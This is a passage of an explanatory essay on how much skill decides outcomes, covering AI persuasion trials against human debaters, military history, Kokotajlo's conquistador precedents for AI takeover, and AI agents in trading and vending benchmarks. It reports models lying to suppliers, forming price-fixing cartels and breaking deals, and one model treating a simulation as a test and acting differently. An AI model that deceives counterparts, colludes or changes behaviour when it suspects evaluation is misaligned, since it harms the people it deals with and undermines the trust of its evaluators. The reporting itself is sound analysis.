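Field experiments measure the effect of a little extra campaigning, because the voters whom canvassers skip still see the advertisements, debates and news. They can't measure the effect of a whole presidential campaign, because no party will let researchers cancel its campaign at random. The net effect of two able campaigns can be close to zero even if each has a large effect. Suppose that each side's whole campaign would move the vote by five points if the other side did nothing. When both campaign equally well, the result stays where it was, but a side that stopped campaigning would lose five points.

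An average effect can also hide differences between voters. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but affected particular groups differently.

Even a small net effect can decide a close election. In an even race where the final vote share typically differs from the forecast by about 2.5 points, half a point of extra support raises the chance of winning from 50 to 58 percent, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The same half point would rarely change the result for a candidate who was ten points behind.

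### Chatbots as campaigners

A canvasser can talk to only one household at a time, whereas an AI model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Vargiu and Nai describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature*, on the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

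Lin and colleagues also tried to persuade people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and the effect was more than 10 points. Most people had heard much more about Harris and Trump than about the ballot measure, which may explain the difference. Voters can also rely on party loyalty when choosing a candidate, but often not when deciding about psychedelic drugs.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model moved opinions by 11.8 points. Talking with a model was 41 to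 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short message written by one.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were fairly small. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were the same size, because OpenAI had refined them differently after initial training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point.

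Telling the models to provide facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories or appeals to moral values. It also made some of them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed this instruction, fact-checking software rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since one model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make up information became no more persuasive. The models probably became less accurate because they were making so many claims.

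### Against debaters and canvassers

Unlike these trials, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed a British policy by text, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

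The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
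|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching had the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by only about 1 point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's.

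Only about 5 points separate an ordinary person from a coached debater at this task. The AI models beat the debaters by almost as much, so the debaters were not as close to the limit as a study of humans alone might have suggested. Stronger models have since replaced several of the ones tested.

### An advantage in speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version that had to write short messages at a human pace. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

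Among the groups of humans and AI models, those that made more claims persuaded more people. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since they were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

The result doesn't fully support either side of the argument about superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed is the main human weakness and that most tasks don't require it. At equal speed, the debaters did as well as the AI, which fits their view that people are good at persuasion. But speed turned out to help a lot in political conversation. The slowed AI might also have done better with a different strategy, because it was still instructed to win by providing information.

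The rules may have exaggerated the gap because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff a library of ready answers, which is the kind of simple tool that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows.

### How much of the effect lasts

About a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the trials with 707 issues. The contest with debaters had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months after the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again.

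After ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the effects had kept fading at the first month's rate of about 60 percent a month, almost nothing would have remained. Most of the persuasion therefore seems to disappear early, while a small part may last much longer, although this comparison combines different experiments and models.

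A campaign would therefore do best to talk to people just before the election, when its rivals are also trying hardest and voters know most about the candidates.

### Is giving away a pound against one's interests?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is only about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People give up nothing when they change their opinion about a policy in a survey, so the contest with debaters doesn't test the prediction.

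The last of the four experiments comes closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked by text with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Typing instead of talking may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, but a threefold difference is large.

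The AI persuaded people to act against their interests only in the narrow financial sense that every donation left the donor poorer. Most people have a wider view of their interests, and someone who cares about children and gives 50 pence to help them has spent money on something she wants. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about an earlier test before the new experiment, so they are not changing the terms of their prediction to save it.

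Experiments on petitions support their distinction. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. These effects were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI had mostly persuaded people to act on views they already held.

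A proper test would measure actions that people regret once they understand them, such as sending their savings to a swindler. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment. Police records might show how much money AI swindlers take, but that amount would depend on how many people were contacted as well as how persuasive each message was.

Narayanan and Kapoor's specific prediction therefore remains untested, but their reason for it looks weaker. They expected humans to be near the limit of what is possible in persuasion, and in these trials AI moved opinions well beyond the best human result. They could reply that typing speed is a minor limitation like impatience, and they had said it was unclear how much to allow for impatience. But a campaign could still lose votes to an opponent whose only advantage was writing faster.

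### From a paid conversation to an election

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk about politics, but a campaign has to get voters' attention first. If a month before a statewide election a campaign texts 3 million voters an invitation to chat with its AI, and 1 percent have a full conversation, that makes 30,000 conversations.

Suppose also that each conversation raises support by 3 points, as in the best case for Harris and Trump, and that this means 3 extra supporters per 100 people. The campaign gains 900 supporters. If a third of the effect lasts until election day, 300 remain, and if two-thirds of them vote, the campaign gains 200 votes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

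| Change | Net votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| The AI is twice as persuasive | 400 |
| The conversations take place on the eve of the election, so nothing fades | 600 |
| The vote is about an unfamiliar ballot measure, and each conversation moves opinion by 12 points | 800 |
| Ten percent of voters have a conversation | 2,000 |
| The rival's human persuaders hold as many conversations | About 90 |
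| The rival's AI holds as many conversations | 0 |

The second-to-last row assumes that humans are 57 percent as persuasive as the AI, as they were in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up. A rival with only human persuaders could cancel the AI's effect by holding about 1.8 times as many conversations, but it would have to pay the persuaders.

If all 200 votes came from the rival's supporters, the margin would change by 400, which is less than the 537 votes that decided Florida. A gain of 2,000 votes would have been more than enough. The number of votes gained is persuasiveness multiplied by the number of conversations, so doubling either has the same effect, but the number of conversations can usually grow much more. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about online content, where the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive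 it is.

A more capable AI might write better invitations and so get more voters to respond. The company that runs a popular chatbot could reach voters even more easily, without texting anyone, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Users might notice the attempt to persuade them, however, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that a chatbot loses influence when people think it favors one side. Simply labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

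Rivals and journalists can also respond in a real election. In the experiments, nobody pointed out which of the AI's 37 claims were false. If a campaign made many dubious claims to voters, its opponent could quote the worst of them in an advertisement. But the opponent would have to reach the same voters, and it might not know what the AI had told each of them in private.

The example leaves out turnout, which may be where AI could gain the most votes. If the same 30,000 conversations were with supporters and raised their turnout by 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain 1,500 votes without changing anyone's mind. The 5-point increase is only an assumption, and voting may require a trip to a polling place weeks later, whereas signing a petition at the end of a chat takes a minute.

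The petition experiments give some reason to think that mobilizing people depends less on skill than changing their minds does. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act. The worst raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points and the best, which combined the others, by 23.7, so getting people into the conversation at all mattered more than choosing the best strategy. The strategy that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures. Even a campaign that reached everyone could only turn out the supporters it had, and the fundamentals largely determine how many there are.

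## Battle records and cases of conquest

Wars are much rarer than elections and differ from one another in many ways, so it is much harder to measure how much skill helps in war than in chess.

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards because chance plays such a large part in both. He used *friction* to mean the many small mishaps that spoil simple plans, such as a messenger getting lost or rain turning a road to mud. If an attack depends on ten independent steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole attack goes to plan about 60 percent of the time. An army that trained until each step succeeded 99 percent of the time would raise this to about 90 percent. Skill can therefore reduce friction but not remove it.

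*Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, retells a conversation between the physicist Enrico Fermi and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the first atomic bomb. Groves said that a great general was one who had won five battles in a row, and that about three generals in a hundred were great. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would win five in a row by luck. But Groves was guessing at the number. If half of all generals won 60 percent of their battles and the other half won 40 percent, between four and five in a hundred would win five in a row, and a guess is too imprecise to distinguish that from three.

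### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality would combine in a battle without any luck. Suppose that armies of *A* and *B* soldiers shoot at each other, that each soldier in the first army puts *a* enemies out of action per minute, and that each soldier in the second puts *b* out of action. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

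So *aA*² and *bB*² both fall at the rate of 2*abAB*, and the difference between them never changes. The army with the larger value at the start wins. An army's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, and a force outnumbered two to one needs four times the quality to match its enemy. Numbers matter so much because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more soldiers.

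The same formula shows how much a commander can gain by choosing when to fight. An army of 1,000 would lose to an equally good army of 1,400. But if it could fight the larger army in two separate halves of 700, it would have 714 soldiers left after destroying the first half and about 140 after destroying the second.

The square law assumes that every soldier can see and hit an enemy. If the armies meet in a narrow pass and fight one against one, extra soldiers must wait, and strength is quality multiplied by numbers. The same is true when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger army offers more targets. In these cases, a force outnumbered two to one needs only twice the quality to match its enemy. The basic equations also leave out reinforcements and retreat, though most armies withdraw or surrender long before they lose every soldier.

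Evidence for the law from real battles is mixed. In 1954, J. H. Engel fitted it closely to American losses on Iwo Jima, with an adjustment for reinforcements, but he had no daily record of Japanese losses to check it against. Daniel Willard's 1962 study of about 1,500 older land battles found that the law fitted them poorly.

### How armies use their soldiers

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its troops predicts results better than its size or technology alone. Modern weapons can kill anyone they can hit, so successful armies spread out, use cover, hold reserves far behind the front, and have some troops suppress the enemy with fire while others advance. Biddle calls this the modern system. It is difficult to learn because small groups must act on their own while still working together.

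Biddle's evidence came from statistics on wars and battles, computer simulations and three detailed case studies. Population, economic output and the size of the armed forces predicted the winners of wars hardly better than a coin toss. In March 1918, German troops broke through British lines although the technology of the time favored the defender. In July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, and lost hundreds of tanks to gain a few miles. Biddle attributes both results to how the two sides used their forces.

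The link between numbers and victory may also look weak because a badly outnumbered state usually avoids war unless it has some other advantage, such as better troops or a strong ally. In many of the wars that do happen, the smaller side therefore has such an advantage, which makes numbers seem to matter less than they do. Battle records also rarely show how well soldiers used cover, so Biddle's statistical tests relied on rough substitutes. Historians who judge this from case studies already know who won, which may bias their judgment of who fought well. The strategist Lawrence Freedman also objected that a theory of battle is not a theory of war, since an army can win battles and still lose the war.

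Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel turned historian, tried to measure each army's skill. His model estimated the strength of both sides from their soldiers, weapons, terrain and other circumstances, and he then compared the estimates with the result of the battle. If the model rated a German force at 80 percent of its opponent's strength but the two fought to a draw, Dupuy would put the Germans' relative combat effectiveness at 1/0.8, or 1.25. Across dozens of engagements in 1943 and 1944, he estimated that German ground troops were about 20 percent more effective than British and American ones. If we treat effectiveness as quality in Lanchester's formula, that advantage would offset the enemy having about 10 percent more soldiers.

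Dupuy's number includes the effects of everything his model left out, including luck, surprise and mistakes in the records. John Sloan Brown, a historian and army officer, objected that too many of the engagements pitted elite German armored divisions against ordinary American ones. Averaging over many battles reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove an error that affects every battle in the same direction, such as overrating the value of Allied air support.

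### Fighter pilots

Military records seldom show what one soldier contributed to a battle, but air forces counted the planes each fighter pilot shot down. Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022), in *Killer Incentives*, studied 5,081 German pilots who shot down at least one plane in the Second World War. The top 1 percent scored 15 percent of the 55,000 victories, and the top 5 percent scored 43 percent.

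Even equally good pilots would have had very unequal victory totals, because those who happened to survive kept adding to theirs. German pilots had no fixed tour of duty, and about four-fifths of those in the data died, were captured or left with serious injuries. If every pilot had faced the same risk of defeat before each new victory and had fought until he lost, the top 1 percent would have had about 5 percent of the victories and the top 5 percent about 20 percent. The real shares were more than twice as large, so something besides lucky survival must have set the best pilots apart.

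Part of it was opportunity. The average pilot on the eastern front scored 1.15 victories a month, compared with 0.39 in the west, and was slightly less likely to drop out of the data. That works out to 27 victories per pilot lost in the east and 7 in the west.

Pilots could also raise their scores by taking more risks. When the armed forces' daily bulletin honored a pilot, his former squadron mates went from 0.7 victories a month to 1.4, and their monthly death rate rose from 2.7 percent to over 4.1. Ager and colleagues compared them with pilots whose former comrades had similar records but received no mention. The best fifth of the former squadron mates gained about one victory a month. The others gained only about 0.2, and their risk of dropping out of the data, usually through death, rose by 164 percent. The risk may also have risen for the best pilots, but the estimate is imprecise. Skill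 seems to have determined how much a pilot gained from trying harder.

Simkin and Roychowdhury give luck a larger role. They studied 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War, who had 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats, counting only death or capture as a defeat. The most successful, Manfred von Richthofen, won 80 times. Overall, the pilots lost 10.7 percent of their fights. If every pilot had that same chance of losing each fight, there would still be a 29 percent chance that at least one of them would win 80 in a row.

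The risk varied among pilots, however. Pilots lost their first recorded fight 25 percent of the time, but those who reached a fifth lost it only 7 percent of the time. Either the weaker pilots had died or the survivors had learned. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how much ability varied, assuming that nobody learned. They put Richthofen's risk of defeat at 2.5 percent per fight and calculated that about 27 percent of pilots were at least as good. They concluded that the top scores were mostly due to luck.

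Their figures are also consistent with a large role for skill. A pilot with a 2.5 percent risk of losing each fight has a 13 percent chance of winning 80 in a row, while one with a 25 percent risk has a chance of about one in ten billion. Ability or experience was therefore necessary for such a record, though not enough to guarantee it. Their model also takes the number of fights as given, but finding the enemy and choosing when to attack are part of a pilot's skill.

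Germany lost the air war despite the skill of its best pilots. Ager and colleagues report that by 1944 Germany was short of fuel and outnumbered on both fronts, and that its new pilots had less than half the training hours of British and American ones. In May 1944 alone, it lost a quarter of its fighter pilots.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes won far more than their numbers would suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo attributed the conquests mainly to better technology and strategy. He argued that a group can take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world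 combined.

In 1520, Cortés had to flee the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a rival city, and organized a general uprising. When he returned to attack the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city. By the square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting alone would each have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match 80,000 of them.

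Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasize these allies, the divisions among local peoples, and disease. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, including the Aztec ruler who had driven Cortés out. Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers in 1532, as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending. He captured the winner at a meeting.

Kokotajlo replies that disease can't be the main explanation, because Afonso succeeded in Asia, where disease gave Europeans no such advantage. But Afonso captured ports that ships could supply and defend, not inland empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. European skill and technology may not have been enough to conquer a continent without epidemics.

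The role of allies is harder to assess, because winning them over is itself a skill. Cortés recognized that many cities resented Aztec rule and used this against the empire. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting, and they may have thought they were using him. The Spanish later broke their agreements with their allies and came to dominate them too. Cortés never had a decisive advantage over all the peoples of Mexico combined, but he didn't need one because they never united against him.

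These three cases also leave out the expeditions that failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four survived. Estimating a small group's chances would require counting every attempt.

Nothing suggests that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated. Pizarro grew up illiterate, and Spanish rivals murdered him in 1541. His side had steel, horses, oceangoing ships and the example of Cortés, who had also taken a ruler hostage. The conquests are better evidence of what new technology and knowledge can do against divided opponents than of what superior thinking can do. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion.

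### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can run simulated wars as often as they like. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both players announced an action and secretly chose their real one, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

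| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The totals are weak evidence of which model was best, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least 8 of 12 about 19 percent of the time. The evidence that deadlines mattered is stronger. If they made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole reason.

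Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its promise, which let its opponents escalate safely even though it had more nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end, against opponents that had come to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, predicted that GPT-5.2 would only stage a nuclear demonstration, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike. A model's skill at this game depended so much on the situation that a single rating would be misleading.

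Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one and told only that player that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced its less extreme choice.

These games are not evidence about combat. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and a player could win with a nuclear strike that in reality might have led to the destruction of its own cities. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, whereas no country has used one in war since 1945. No model ever made a concession. No humans played, so the results also can't show whether a model would do better than a human leader.

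### Mass, concealment and command

In RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI would favor quantity or quality, hiding or finding, centralized or decentralized command, and attack or defense in cyberspace. They tentatively conclude that it would favor quantity, deception and decentralized command.

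The argument for numbers is that if AI can fly drones, each drone no longer needs a skilled human. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the First World War. The model is probably Lanchester's square law, which assumes that the drones can find their targets. Deception is meant to prevent that, and a side with better decoys could make many of the enemy's drones useless.

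Analysts disagree less about command. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) reports warnings that the chaos of war makes AI more useful to commanders on the spot than to a distant headquarters that could use it to direct every unit. Large headquarters are also easy targets, as Russia found when strikes in Ukraine killed several of its generals. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* likewise argues that AI can select the few facts a local commander needs, but does not test this.

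CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends smaller military staffs that use AI to plan faster. It claims that "tempo beats mass", because small staffs that kept adjusting their plans produced more workable options, faster, than large traditional ones (key findings republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). But having more options does not guarantee victory, and even a good plan needs enough soldiers and ammunition to carry it out.

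Combat had provided little evidence on these questions when Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described a visit to Ukraine in 2024. Both sides were using many drones, but people flew most of them by remote control. These drones depended completely on the radio link to their pilots, so an enemy could defeat even a skilled pilot by jamming it.

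## Trials of AI agents that trade, run businesses and negotiate

Researchers can give different AI models the same task, money and instructions and compare the results. Such trials come closer than most historical records to measuring directly how much skill improves performance, because different generals, for example, can't be made to fight the same battle.

### Trading with real and pretend money

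Nof1, a company that applies AI to financial markets, ran a contest called Alpha Arena from October 18 to November 3, 2025. The company gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on an exchange where traders can borrow to enlarge their bets. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
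| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Anyone who had kept the $10,000 in cash would have come third. The standings also changed a lot during the contest. DeepSeek was up 46 percent at one point, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, and finished up 5 percent. TheBitTimes' *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025) reported a gain of more than 14 percent for Grok, which finished down 58 percent.

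Nof1 then had eight models trade American shares for two weeks in four contests at once. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four. If every model were equally likely to make or lose money in each contest, at least one of the eight would make money in all four about 40 percent of the time. Most models lost money, which makes Grok's record more impressive, but one lucky guess about the market could have made money in all four contests because they covered the same two weeks. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the top two in the first season, each had less than $6,000 shortly after this one, according to AIgazine.

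In a larger trial, *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) of the University of Illinois followed 21 models for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The models received real prices and news but traded with pretend money. They divided one portfolio among 15 American shares and cash, and another among ten questions on Polymarket, a prediction market.

All 21 models made money on shares, with returns between 1.8 and 6.3 percent. The results table includes no passive portfolio of the same shares, so the gains may reflect only a rising market. On Polymarket, returns ranged from −58 to +21 percent, and 17 models lost money. OpenAI's o3 had the second-best return on shares and the second-worst on Polymarket. Across all the models, success in one market was almost uncorrelated with success in the other.

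Returns on shares also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the models' scores on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. On Polymarket the correlation was −0.38, so the models that users preferred tended to do worse.

### Why 50 days are too few

The value of a typical share portfolio in LiveTradeBench fluctuated enough to give its returns a standard deviation of about 10 percent a year. A year has about 252 trading days, so the standard deviation over 50 days is

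10 × √(50/252) ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

That is as large as the gap between the best model and the worst. Much of the fluctuation came from movements of the whole market, which affected every model. But even if these shared movements accounted for 90 percent of the variance, luck would still give the models' returns a standard deviation of 1.4 points (4.5 × √0.1). The actual standard deviation was 1.3 points, so twenty-one equally skilled models could have produced results much like these.

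Suppose one model is truly better than another by three points a year, which would be a valuable edge. Under the same assumption, its expected lead after 50 days is 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it would be ahead only 62 percent of the time. It would need about nine years to build a lead twice its standard error, and human fund managers need similarly long records.

The low correlation with LMArena scores is weak evidence that capability doesn't help traders. If skill accounted for a tenth of the variation in returns, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with returns at only about 0.32. With 21 models, chance typically moves a correlation up or down by about 0.22.

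Yu and colleagues found a better way to test for skill, by recalculating each model's returns as if it had made its trades a few days late. If the trades were random, the delay shouldn't matter on average. On Polymarket it reduced returns by about 2 percent, which suggests the models were responding to real information. On shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

The clearest differences in these contests came from large losses. On Polymarket, holding only cash would have beaten 17 of the 21 models. A model could therefore have risen far up the rankings by betting less, without finding any good investments.

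### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and has worked with Anthropic, created a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that some early models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to running out of memory.

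Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version, in which each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge, cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The table gives average final balances, with each developer's older models first. The figures come from Andon Labs, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* and, for the newest models, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

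| Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619; GPT-6 Astra: $15,515; GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: about $5,500; Gemini 4 Carbon: $16,484 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: $35; Grok 4.5: $3,887; Grok 4.6: $9,047; Grok 4.7: $10,537 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: $8,018; Opus 4.7: $10,937; Opus 5: $11,182; Fable 5.1: $5,422; Opus 5.5: $9,235; Fable 5.2: $9,628 |

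Capability clearly helps on this benchmark. The best score rose by about $822 a month in a nearly straight line, with no sign of leveling off, and it still seems to have plenty of room to rise. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs, the benchmark's designer, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, almost four times Gemini 4 Carbon's result. At $822 a month, AI would need nearly five more years to reach that amount. However, the estimate does not come from a person's actual run.

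Luck matters less here than in the trading contests, because Andon Labs can repeat the whole year. It averages five or six runs for each model and publishes a margin of error for most scores. If those margins are standard errors, GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,578 over Opus 4.7 is nearly three times the standard error of that difference, while Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 is a tenth of the standard error, so Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 may be equally good.

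Much of the early improvement came from avoiding gross errors. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and it bought soda for $2.40 a can. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 a can. According to Andon Labs, the best models work at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Any competent shopkeeper would try to do the same, so these gains don't depend on strategies new to people.

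### When a newer model earns less

Anthropic's newer models did not always do better than older ones. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes that model as much worse at the task than Opus 4.7 but better aligned, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. A post collected by Backlist attributes part of the decline to the model's weakness against agents that try to exploit it.

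Fable 5.2 recognized the simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the model's low score. A model with the same ability that treated the simulation as a real business might have earned more.

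Scores also depend on how willing a model is to lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 79% of the real prices. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned far more than Opus, so lying wasn't necessary for a high score. But a model that became more honest without becoming less capable might earn less.

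### Several machines on one street

In Vending-Bench Arena, AI models run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs tested three models both alone and against each other.

| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol, the most capable model, still won three of the four games. But competition halved the gap between the highest and lowest balances, from about $5,200 to $2,600. Four games are too few to show how reliable that pattern is.

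The models' ranking can also change when they compete directly. GPT-5.5 earned about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, but it beat Opus in the arena, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had a strong interest in publicizing the result.

The models can email each other, and some do so to fix prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model's profit in the arena depends partly on whether its rivals keep their promises, which it can influence but not control.

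### A real shop with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which lost money and let employees talk it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures and tools, which mostly prevented obvious mistakes. The agent, Claudius, had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and it could always see what it had paid for an item.

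Anthropic also added an AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

It's impossible to tell from the second phase how much the better models contributed, because the tools and instructions also changed, and the employees who were Claudius's customers had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a trading benchmark, Agent Market Arena, that addresses this problem by running several models within each of several agent designs.

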